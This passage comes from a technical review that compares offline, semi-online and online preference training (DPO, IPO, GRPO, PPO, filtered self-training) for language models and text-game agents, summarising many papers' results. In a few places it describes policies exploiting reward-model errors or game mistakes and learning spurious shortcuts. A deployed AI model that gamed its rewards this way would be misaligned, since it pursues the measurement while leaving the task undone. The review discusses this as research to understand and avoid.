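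The source of the responses can create a false goal too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine datasets in which one model writes every winner and another writes every loser. If a feature unrelated to quality, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_w$ of the winners and $p_l$ of the losers, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

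$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_w - p_l \rvert.$$

If 80% of the winners and 30% of the losers contain lists, a rule that predicts the winner from lists alone is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because every batch contains the same bias. An average over the whole dataset can hide the bias. If winners have more lists than losers in maths but fewer in programming, the differences may cancel overall, but a model can still learn to favour lists in maths and avoid them in programming.

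Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset in which many models wrote the answers and a language model ranked them. They made a second version by replacing the answers, with Qwen3-4B's as winners and Qwen3-0.6B's as losers, and trained six models on each version. All six improved on average with the original data. With the second version, half got worse, and the rest stayed about the same or improved far less. They also trained OLMo2-1B, the model for which the dataset's prompts were chosen. Its average score rose by 4.8 points with the original data. When the answers came from just two models, its score fell by 0.1 points on average across the several pairs tested.

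The original data had both more writers and a judge, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Adding writers without a judge recovered part of the difference for most models. Geng and colleagues got better results with a single pair of writers, which raised OLMo-2-7B from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 from its original preference data. The two teams used different students, writers and training settings, and the conflict between their results is unresolved.

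In the Stanford dataset, every winning command comes from a solver and every losing command is chosen at random, which is the structure Curci and colleagues warn about. A shortest solution rarely needs to drop anything, but random commands sometimes do. An agent could therefore reduce its loss by avoiding "drop" without learning to follow a recipe. A losing command would be more informative if it made sense in general but was wrong for the recipe.

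### Which comparisons deserve a label

When people have to judge the pairs, labels cost much more than candidates. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore suggest generating many responses and choosing which pairs to label. For large enough datasets and under conditions that include the Bradley–Terry model, they show that DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most about

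$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $C$ a constant. The matrix $I$ records how much each direction of change in the model's weights affects its behaviour, and $\Sigma_D$ how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction. The dagger marks a form of matrix inverse. The trace becomes large when the labels reveal little about a direction that matters. A lower bound of the same form shows that no other learner can do much better with the same choice of pairs.

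Suppose two independent skills matter equally. If 90% of the comparisons test the first skill and 10% test the second, the trace is $1/0.9 + 1/0.1 \approx 11.1$. With an even split it is 4, so the lopsided dataset needs almost three times as many labels for the same guarantee.

The best choice of pairs depends on the policy that training is supposed to find, so Han and colleagues calculate it for the starting model instead. In simulations, this worked almost as well as using the policy that training was supposed to find. Picking responses in proportion to how likely the starting model was to write them did badly. In one simulation, more labels hardly helped because the same few responses were repeatedly compared with each other.

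Two tests with language models gave the method some practical support. In the first, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from only 175 comparisons, and it earned more reward for a given distance from the starting model when trained on the chosen pairs than on arbitrary ones. In the second, which used a public dataset of 160,800 chatbot comparisons, a model trained on a selected half won more often than one trained on an arbitrary half, as judged by GPT-4.1. Both tests compared the method only with arbitrary selection, which is easy to beat, so they don't show how it compares with other careful methods.

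### The agent's own mistakes as losers

If an expert supplies the winners, the remaining question is where to find useful losers. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, take them from the agent itself. Their method, from July 2026, turns recorded expert runs into preference pairs without a judge or a reward model:

1. Train the agent on the expert runs with SFT, and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
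2. At a state from an expert run, let the agent propose four actions, but don't carry them out.
3. Discard any proposal that has an invalid format or makes the same decision as the expert. If nothing remains, skip this state.
4. Pair the expert's action, as the winner, with the remaining proposal that the agent considers most likely.
5. Train on these pairs for a while, then return to step 2 with the updated agent. There are five such rounds.

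At the stove with a raw pepper, the agent might propose "fry pepper", "eat pepper" twice and "open fridge". "Fry pepper" matches the expert's action, so "eat pepper", the more likely of the two mistakes, becomes the loser. This choice is compatible with Han and colleagues' warning about likely responses, because they want to find out which of two responses people prefer, whereas Chen and Yuille treat the expert's action as correct and want to remove an error. Chen and Yuille assume that every action that differs from the expert's is worse, which will sometimes be false, for instance when an agent can collect two ingredients in either order.

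Two additions keep training stable. The first is an *SFT anchor*, which adds $\lambda = 0.5$ times the SFT loss on the winner to the DPO loss. In the example at the start of this section, the winner's log-probability fell from −10 to −12. With the anchor, that change would raise the SFT term from 5 to 6, outweighing the drop in the DPO loss. The total loss would rise from 5.69 to 6.15, so training would not favour the change.

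The second addition rewrites each pair in several formats, varying the tool-call syntax, the tool names or both. The winner and loser always share a format, so the agent can't tell them apart by format. This removes one of the shortcuts that Curci and colleagues describe. Another variant inserts a failed tool call and an error message into the history, so that the agent practises choosing the right action after a mistake.

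Chen and Yuille tested the method on τ-bench retail, where an agent uses tools to handle the requests of a simulated shop customer over many turns. These are the success rates for three sizes of Qwen3.5, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| SFT | 18.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% |
| SFT with several formats | 22.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| DFT, a modified form of SFT | 25.4% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
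| GRPO | 32.1% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |

With the largest model, Agentic-DPO had nearly twice the success rate of SFT and came within 1.4 points of GRPO, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation. Each Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, which had to play out whole conversations. DFT closed more than half of the gap between SFT and Agentic-DPO without using any rejected examples, so part of SFT's shortfall came from how it used the expert data.

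GRPO may have been at a disadvantage, because Chen and Yuille gave it groups of only four attempts. They note that on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, all four attempts often had the same result, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. The retail test tasks may also overlap with the training data, because Chen and Yuille trained on released retail runs and tested on the released retail tasks. They describe a held-out split for their web-browsing test but not for the retail one.

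They studied the parts of the method on StableToolBench, with both the normal prompts and versions with changes such as renamed tools or added filler. These are the results for the 2B model:

| Training | Normal prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1% | 52.3% |
| SFT with several formats | 83.4% | 81.1% |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| – without the first round of SFT | 0% | 0% |
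| – without the SFT anchor | 72.5% | 68.2% |
| – without several formats | 88.0% | 76.6% |

Without initial SFT, the agent's output was all too malformed to grade. Training on several formats mainly helped with altered prompts. The agent trained without the anchor had already had SFT with several formats, which scored 83.4% by itself, so training on preferences alone lowered its score by about 11 points. Preference training helped only when combined with continued imitation.

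The preference term in the loss is very weak. Chen and Yuille set $\beta$ to 0.008 and divide it by the square root of the action's length. Even before that division, if the losers are random samples from the reference policy, the preference term initially pushes in the same direction as SFT with a weight of $\beta/2 = 0.004$, while the anchor has a weight of 0.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the anchor, which gives the agent extra imitation training concentrated on states where at least one of its four proposals differed from the expert's action. Continuing with SFT alone on those states would separate the two effects, but none of the ablations does this.

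The figures for SFT with several formats also conflict. The main results give 81.1% on altered prompts, but the nine separate results for the same kinds of alteration average about 61%. The preference stage added either about 4 points or about 26, depending on which figure is right.

The gains were much smaller on a different test of tool use, for which the 9B model had no specific training. On the harder part, Agentic-DPO raised the untrained model's score from 56.1% to 57.2%, while SFT lowered it to 51.5%.

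### Whether fresh losers still count as offline

Chen and Yuille call their method offline because the agent never acts in the environment during training. It is semi-online by the definition used here, because each of the five rounds draws new losers from a recent version of the policy. The situations and winners stay fixed. The agent gets new examples of what it would do wrong but never observes the consequences of those actions.

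The refreshes may not be essential. On StableToolBench, the 9B model reached its best result after one round, while the 2B model gained from several and then began to overfit. With a single round, one could sample all the losers after the initial SFT and save the pairs before preference training starts. That would be strictly offline, though the pairs would still be tailored to one agent.

Preferences can also become redundant when the losers come from the current policy. Pan and colleagues analyse a simplified version of online DPO that does this with fixed winners, and find that it essentially reduces to SFT on the winners. Using the agent's most likely mistake as the loser makes the two methods differ somewhat. If the agent gives the wrong actions "eat pepper" and "open fridge" probabilities of 30% and 20%, SFT lowers both in proportion to those probabilities, while the preference term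 mainly lowers "eat pepper".

Every pair begins in a situation that the expert reached, however often the rejected options change. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their agent can't learn about the new situations its own mistakes would create, and that tasks far beyond the expert's experience may still require online training. The errors they insert cover only part of this gap. A failed tool call changes nothing in the environment, so the agent can try another, but an agent that has burnt its only pepper needs to know what to do without one.

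## Offline and online training from the same preferences

The fourth premise of the Stanford claim is that a fixed dataset is enough, so the agent doesn't need to explore. The students' experiment can't test this, because their offline agents learned from a solver and their online agent did not. In a fair test, both learners start with the same comparisons and differ only in the source of their training samples. The offline learner trains directly on the comparisons, while the online learner fits a reward model to them, generates new answers during training, and learns from the reward model's ranking of those answers.

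It isn't obvious that the online learner should do better, because its reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the original comparisons, and generating more answers doesn't add any.

### The same loss with two sources of samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran such a test at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public datasets of comparisons: summaries, helpful replies, harmless replies, and chatbot answers from Chat Arena. To measure quality without new human judgements, they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the comparisons, treated its preferences as the truth, and used it to relabel all the pairs.

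The offline learner trained on the relabelled pairs. For the online learner, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and had it rank fresh answers from the current policy. Both learners started from the same 770-million-parameter model and minimised the same loss, IPO (identity preference optimisation):

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - c)^2\big].$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios from the DPO loss. That loss keeps falling as $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ grows, whereas the IPO loss is smallest when the difference equals a fixed value $c$.

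Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model, which they treated as the budget. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The lead was clear for summaries and helpful replies and smaller on the other two. The offline results came from many combinations of settings and the online results from only one, which gave the offline learner more chances to do well. However, the comparison does not account for computation, and offline training needs much less of it.

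Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of answer | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The answers in the offline data are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
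| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on the original pairs with its win rate | Accuracy did not predict the win rate |
| The loss causes the gap | Ignore the loser and imitate the winner | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The policies are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. An offline learner that receives the online run's pairs in their original order repeats that run exactly, since it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. Shuffling the pairs removed most of the benefit, although light shuffling did no harm. IPO therefore seems to work better when each pair comes from roughly the policy that is learning from it.

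This result has exceptions. When the learner only imitated winners, training on the shuffled pairs worked as well as training online. Larger policies also lost less from shuffling on two of the three tasks. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for large models than for the small ones.

Offline training on pairs of answers from the finished online policy achieved little, even though these answers were much better than those in the original dataset. Pairing answers from an early and a late version of the online policy gave a larger difference in quality but also did badly. In the best datasets, the starting model might have written at least one answer in each pair. This isn't always necessary, since Geng and colleagues improved Tülu with pairs written entirely by two Qwen models. The pattern still supports Agentic-DPO's practice of taking rejected examples from the agent itself.

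Offline training also did better at its stated objective, ranking the original pairs correctly, but it produced worse answers than online training. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half. The probability of the winning answers fell in every run, and it fell most in the offline runs, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier.

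### How often the data need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues made a similar comparison with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied how often the policy that generated the data was refreshed. They trained it on maths problems, with a program that checked the answers, and separately on instructions from chatbot users, with a reward model that scored the replies. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model. The number $s$ is again the number of updates between refreshes, and GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

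| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

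Offline DPO achieved just over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO were within one point of each other on both maths tests, and each did better on one of the chat tests. GRPO uses the rewards directly, while online DPO turns them into preferences, so whether training was online or offline mattered more here than whether it used rewards or preferences.

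On maths, refreshing the generator every 100 updates ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing it after each one, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless. On chat, $s=100$ made training unstable, perhaps because 32 updates already covered all 1,000 prompts. The low Arena-Hard score for $s=10$ may reflect the judge, since an older version of GPT-4 rated it almost the same as $s=5$. Semi-online training also lets many machines generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

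This experiment uses the same judge for offline and online training, but the online learners receive a new label for every new answer. On maths, those labels come from an accurate checker, so they add information. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of the effect of sampling alone than Tang and colleagues' experiment, but a more realistic one for tasks like the cooking game, where checking another attempt takes almost no effort.

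### Data that improve with the policy

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to how the data change during training. A fixed dataset from a weak policy contains few of the answers that a good policy would give. In online training, the policy produces more of these answers after one update, so the next batch of comparisons is more useful.

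Their model has a single decision per prompt, fixed features for each answer, and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the current policy's weights and the ideal ones after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ measure how poorly a policy at distance $r$ may cover the ideal policy's behaviour. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a round of DPO on $n$ new comparisons gives

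$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

If $n$ is large enough for the first round to bring the policy closer, $C$ falls, and the same number of comparisons then achieves more. An offline learner's coverage remains that of the starting policy.

An offline learner needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to get within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal weights. An online learner needs about $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger, where $R$ is an upper bound on the distance between the starting weights and the ideal weights. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the offline learner needs a million comparisons and the online learner needs about 39,000, ignoring constants.

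In theory, curated data can do better than these figures suggest. The offline figure of a million applies when the pairs come from the starting policy. If they come from another source, that source's coverage replaces $C$, and an expert with a coverage of 10 would lower the offline requirement to about 1,000. Good curation could therefore remove the online learner's advantage. Online training also has to begin with a batch of about $C$ comparisons, so it still needs many comparisons when the starting model almost never behaves well.

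Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, using a reward model to label the answers. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO. With fresh data, the win rate reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds. Offline training achieved more than two thirds of the online gain, a much larger share than in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment.

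Coverage can't be the whole explanation. A shuffled record of an online run contains answers from the good, late versions of the policy, so by this account it should be an excellent offline dataset, but it usually wasn't for the small models that Tang and colleagues trained with IPO. The theory assumes that the policy class contains the ideal policy and that each round finds the lowest possible loss. These assumptions may be more accurate for larger models.

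### Checking may be easier to learn than generating

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) begins with a proof that offline and online training should perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can represent the same scores and training finds the exact optimum. The second half of the paper examines why a gap appears in practice.

The experiments use summaries of Reddit posts and small Pythia language models. All runs use the DPO loss with the same settings, so only the training pairs differ. For the runs labelled online, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model fitted to the original human comparisons selected the best and the worst as a pair. These are the win rates against human summaries, as judged by GPT-4o:

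| Training pairs | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Original human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Original comparisons, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Summaries by the SFT model, ranked by the reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Summaries by the DPO model, ranked by the reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The run with summaries by the SFT model is offline by the definition used here, because one could generate and rank all its pairs before DPO starts. It still beat training on the human comparisons by about 6 points at both model sizes, and for the larger model, summaries from a newer policy brought no further gain. This supports the use of fixed datasets more than the paper's online label suggests, since much of the benefit came from using a reward model to build a better dataset from the starting model's own answers.

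*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes the value of the reward model to a *generation-verification gap*. Recognising a good summary is often simpler than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. A learner that first finds a simple reward only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies. In support of this, a small reward model was about as good as a much larger one at picking the best of several summaries, even when the larger model had written them.

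The account predicts that online training loses its advantage when checking is as hard as generating. The paper tests this in two ways. When summaries had to be two words long, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO 23.2%. When the reward was the word overlap with a hidden human summary, offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352. A good checker for that reward would need to have memorised the hidden summaries, so it could also generate them.

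Both results fit the theory, but also simpler explanations. A fixed dataset can cover two-word summaries far better than long ones, so the coverage account also predicts a small gap. In the overlap test, the reward model may just have been poor, since the exact wording of a hidden summary can't be inferred from the post.

In the cooking game, checking whether the agent ate the meal is far easier than producing the right sequence of commands. If this account is right, online training should do better there, provided the agent sometimes finishes a meal. The paper predicts a larger gap for tasks with long-range planning, but all its experiments are on summaries.

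### When each method can win

Neither explanation so far allows for a reward model or a policy that is incapable of representing the right answer, whatever its weights. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine such cases, known as misspecification. They compare DPO with the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then maximises its score. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the result depends on what the two networks can represent:

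| What the networks can represent | Which method can do better |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Neither |
| The reward but not the policy | The two-stage method, even against online DPO |
| The policy but not the reward | DPO |
| Neither, with the same limitations | Online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different limitations | Either, depending on the task |

If the policy is too simple, the two-stage method can still find the best policy available, because it has access to the true reward. DPO may end up with a worse policy that fits the comparisons better. If the reward model is too simple, it distorts the preferences before they reach the policy. DPO avoids this because it has no separate reward model. Experiments with GPT-2-large were consistent with this: the two-stage method did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when only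 the last part of the reward model was trained.

Shi and colleagues argue that a limited policy is the more likely problem. A reward model only has to score a finished text. DPO's policy has to give each token a probability that takes account of everything that may follow it:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta}.$$

$y_{<t}$ is the text so far. For the last token, $q^*$ is the final reward. For an earlier token, $q^*$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{q^*/\beta}$ over the reference policy's next choices.

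Suppose taking the pepper leads to a reward of 1 if the agent then fries it and 0 otherwise, with $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy fries the pepper 20% of the time, the value of taking it is $\ln(0.2e + 0.8) \approx 0.30$. If it fries the pepper 60% of the time, the value is about 0.71. The reward is the same in both cases, but DPO has to learn a different function because the reference policy fries the pepper at a different rate.

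This can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which answers have $d$ features but the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted on the assumption that few features matter has an error of at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's error is at least about $d/n$, because $q^*$ combines the reward with the reference policy and may depend on all the features. With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the bounds are 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. They meet at around 1.1 million comparisons, so the advantage is proven only for smaller datasets.

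Shi and colleagues use "sparse" in a different sense, calling a reward sparse when few features affect it, even if the learner receives it after every answer. The cooking game's final reward is sparse in both senses because it arrives once and depends only on whether the agent ate the meal.

The result therefore counts against the Stanford claim. According to this theory, someone with a limited set of good preferences and a simple underlying goal should fit a reward model and maximise its score, because DPO uses the same preferences less efficiently. In the game, the program already supplies the reward, so there is no need to fit a reward model. But the theory also assumes that the second stage finds the best policy for the learned reward. An agent that never finishes a meal fails at that stage, so the argument from exploration still holds.

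### Overoptimisation online and offline

*Overoptimisation* occurs when a policy keeps improving on its training objective while its real quality falls. The usual online example is a policy that exploits errors in its reward model, but offline training can also overoptimise, even though it has no separate reward model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model in both online and offline training, even though IPO has a fixed target. In a summarisation test by Kim and colleagues, offline DPO peaked after one pass through its data and then got worse, while the online version improved over five rounds.

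In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trace the online problem to a change in the answers being scored. The reward model learns from the SFT model's answers but later scores answers from a policy that writes differently. More comparisons from the SFT model may not solve this, because an imperfect reward model's best fit to the SFT model's answers may be a bad fit to the policy's answers.

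Their remedy retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the SFT model and $\pi_i$ the current policy, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The method needs no new labels. These are its win rates against reference answers after two rounds of retraining, as judged by a larger reward model:

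| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | With retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Ordinary online training beat DPO in only three of the six cases, while the remedy won in all six, though only the first row averages several runs. Reweighting may not be the main reason for the remedy's success. Because the weights vary so much, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. They also moved the KL penalty's reference from the SFT model to the latest policy. In a separate test, this change alone raised PPO from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the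 full method reached 71.7%.

The results also depended on the number of labels. DPO did better than PPO with few comparisons but worse with more. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that reward models need less data. In their own tests, Shi and colleagues found that reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit scores, especially with few comparisons. But a reward model can predict preferences better and still have errors large enough for PPO to exploit.

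Training on a learned reward can also damage skills that the reward doesn't measure. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama online on chat alone, its AlpacaEval score nearly doubled, but its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Adding maths problems with a checker to the same run raised its Math500 score to 57.3 and kept the chat gains. A final reward that records real success, as in the cooking game, avoids reward-model errors, but the agent may still exploit mistakes in the game itself.

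### Single answers and long tasks

In nearly all of these experiments, the model writes one answer to a given prompt. The prompts come from a fixed list, so the online and offline learners face the same situations and differ only in the answers they learn from. In a long interactive task, the agent's actions also determine which situations it encounters, so an online agent can practise in situations that a fixed dataset leaves out.

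The traditional argument for online training is that it teaches a learner to recover from its own mistakes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that this argument hardly applies to a language model that can't delete the words it has written. These experiments therefore don't test what may be online training's greatest advantage for agents.

Summarisation experiments leave out the greatest difficulty of sparse-reward learning. A reward model can rank any two summaries, however bad, so the online learner has something to learn from in its first batch. On a sparse-reward task, all the first attempts may earn zero, which leaves the learner with nothing to compare.

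## Offline preferences against online reward in language-model agents

Most tests of language-model agents on long tasks use three text environments. ALFWorld, a household game, gives a reward of 1 for a finished chore and 0 otherwise. WebShop gives a final score between 0 and 1 based on how well the purchase matches the request. ScienceWorld, which covers simple science experiments such as boiling water, also gives a final score between 0 and 1, based on how many subgoals the agent reaches.

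### Expert runs paired with the agent's failures

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with a preference method called ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation). The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with SFT on expert runs, which came from people, GPT-4 or a search program, depending on the environment. The agent then attempted each training task once. If its final reward differed from the expert's, the two complete runs became a preference pair, and the researchers trained the agent on these pairs with DPO. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the updated agent attempted the training tasks again to produce a second set of pairs.

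PPO started from the same SFT agent and maximised the final reward directly. These are the average rewards, multiplied by 100. The unseen tests contain new variations, such as boiling lead instead of water:

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
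| SFT, best of ten attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SFT, also on the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Of the 140 seen ALFWorld tasks, the agent finished 84 before PPO training and 31 after. Song and colleagues blame the instability of PPO, particularly when the reward is either 0 or 1. But a lack of rewards can't explain the drop, because the agent finished 60% of the tasks before training and so would have earned rewards often. As in the Stanford study, training made the agent worse, which suggests poor settings or a badly trained value function.

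The best-of-ten row shows a different obstacle for online training. With ten attempts at each seen ALFWorld task, the SFT agent finished only three more of the 140 tasks than with one. It apparently solved some tasks nearly every time and others never, so repeated attempts at the same task would rarely have given an online learner both a success and a failure to compare. ETO finished nine more tasks than the best of ten attempts. Pairs with an expert's run as the winner could therefore teach the agent things it hardly ever found by itself. (Song and colleagues do not say how random the ten attempts were. At a low sampling temperature they would have been nearly identical.)

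On ALFWorld, ETO solved 19 more of the 274 test tasks than SFT, a lead of 7 points, which is less than twice the standard error. Its 12-point gain on unseen ScienceWorld tasks is more convincing. Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for the first two rounds of ETO and then fell. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and after the second the agent was worse than after SFT alone. Song and colleagues suggest that the agent overfits because every round uses the same tasks and expert runs.

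"Trial and Error: Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization for LLM Agents" also tests ETO on WebShop without any expert runs. Applying DPO to pairs of the untrained model's own attempts lowered the average reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Imitating the better attempts first produced a competent agent with an average reward of 48.4, and DPO then raised that to 51.2. The preferences and the imitation data came from the same final rewards, so the difference lies in how the agent used the rewards.

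### The reward as a filter

*Beyond Policy Optimization* carries this idea further. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Policy Optimization*, argue that a single reward at the end of a long task is a poor learning signal but a good filter for training data. Their method, BPO, has three stages:

1. DeepSeek-R1 supplies some successful runs, and GPT-4o uses them as examples to write more reasoning data. The agent learns from these data with SFT.
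2. The teacher model invents new and longer tasks, and the agent trains on them in order of length.
3. The agent plays in the real environment. Its successful runs join the training data, its failures go in the bin, and SFT starts again on the larger dataset.

They compared BPO with DPO and GRPO on ScienceWorld, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the success rates, with the results after each of BPO's stages:

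| Training | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (BPO's first stage) | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 69.9% | 64.4% |
| SFT, then invented tasks | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| SFT, invented tasks, then filtered self-training | 83.2% | 85.2% |

In this experiment, offline preferences (DPO) beat online reward (GRPO) by 4 points on the seen tasks and 9 on the unseen ones, but both made the agent worse than SFT alone. It's hard to tell why, because the account of the experiment doesn't describe the DPO pairs or give the settings for either method.

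The winning method uses no preferences. It uses the reward to decide which runs to imitate, and this is closer to reward maximisation than the paper's title implies. For a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of $p$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = p\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{run}) \mid \text{success}\big].$$

The expectation on the right is the direction of SFT on the agent's own successes. The first update of filtered self-training therefore points, on average, in the same direction as reward maximisation, apart from the effect of the older data in the mixture. Later updates diverge because self-training keeps using the same runs while the policy changes. Filtered self-training also never trains against the actions in failed runs, which may make it more stable.

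SFT on a successful run reinforces the run's useless actions, just as GRPO does. Filtering therefore does not circumvent the credit assignment problem, although Wang, Ji and colleagues say it does.

Part of BPO's lead also came from data that DPO and GRPO were not trained on. The invented tasks account for 3 of BPO's 7 points over SFT on seen tasks and 2 of 7 on unseen ones. Filtering added the rest, about 4 points on seen tasks and 6 on unseen ones. Song and colleagues found much less benefit from a similar filter. Adding the agent's own successes to the SFT data raised its ScienceWorld success rate from 70.6% to 73.2% on seen tasks but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.1% on unseen ones, while ETO reached 80.3% and 78.2%. The two studies therefore rank preference learning and filtering in opposite orders on the same benchmark.

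Wang, Ji and colleagues also retrained ETO with newer models, and its advantage on ALFWorld disappeared:

| Model and training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ETO | 78.6% | 71.6% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 84.3% | 80.6% | 55.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ETO | 82.1% | 76.1% | 59.3% | 65.9% |

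ETO still helped on ScienceWorld, but with Llama, BPO's first stage reached the same level (76.3% and 77.7%) by imitation alone, using better teacher data. Preference training improved an agent trained on ordinary expert runs, while DPO harmed one trained on the better data.

### A research agent trained offline

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent case for offline training. Their agent answers difficult questions by searching the live web, reading pages and running code. Their pipeline turned obscure facts from web pages into 66,000 questions. Proprietary models then answered questions by searching the web, and filters removed runs with wrong answers, tool errors or faulty reasoning. They used the remaining 33,000 runs, including some from public datasets, for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B.

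The trained agent made several attempts at each question, and a language model judged them on logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per question and about 21,000 in total. The judge did not use the environment's final reward, so it could rank one failed search above another.

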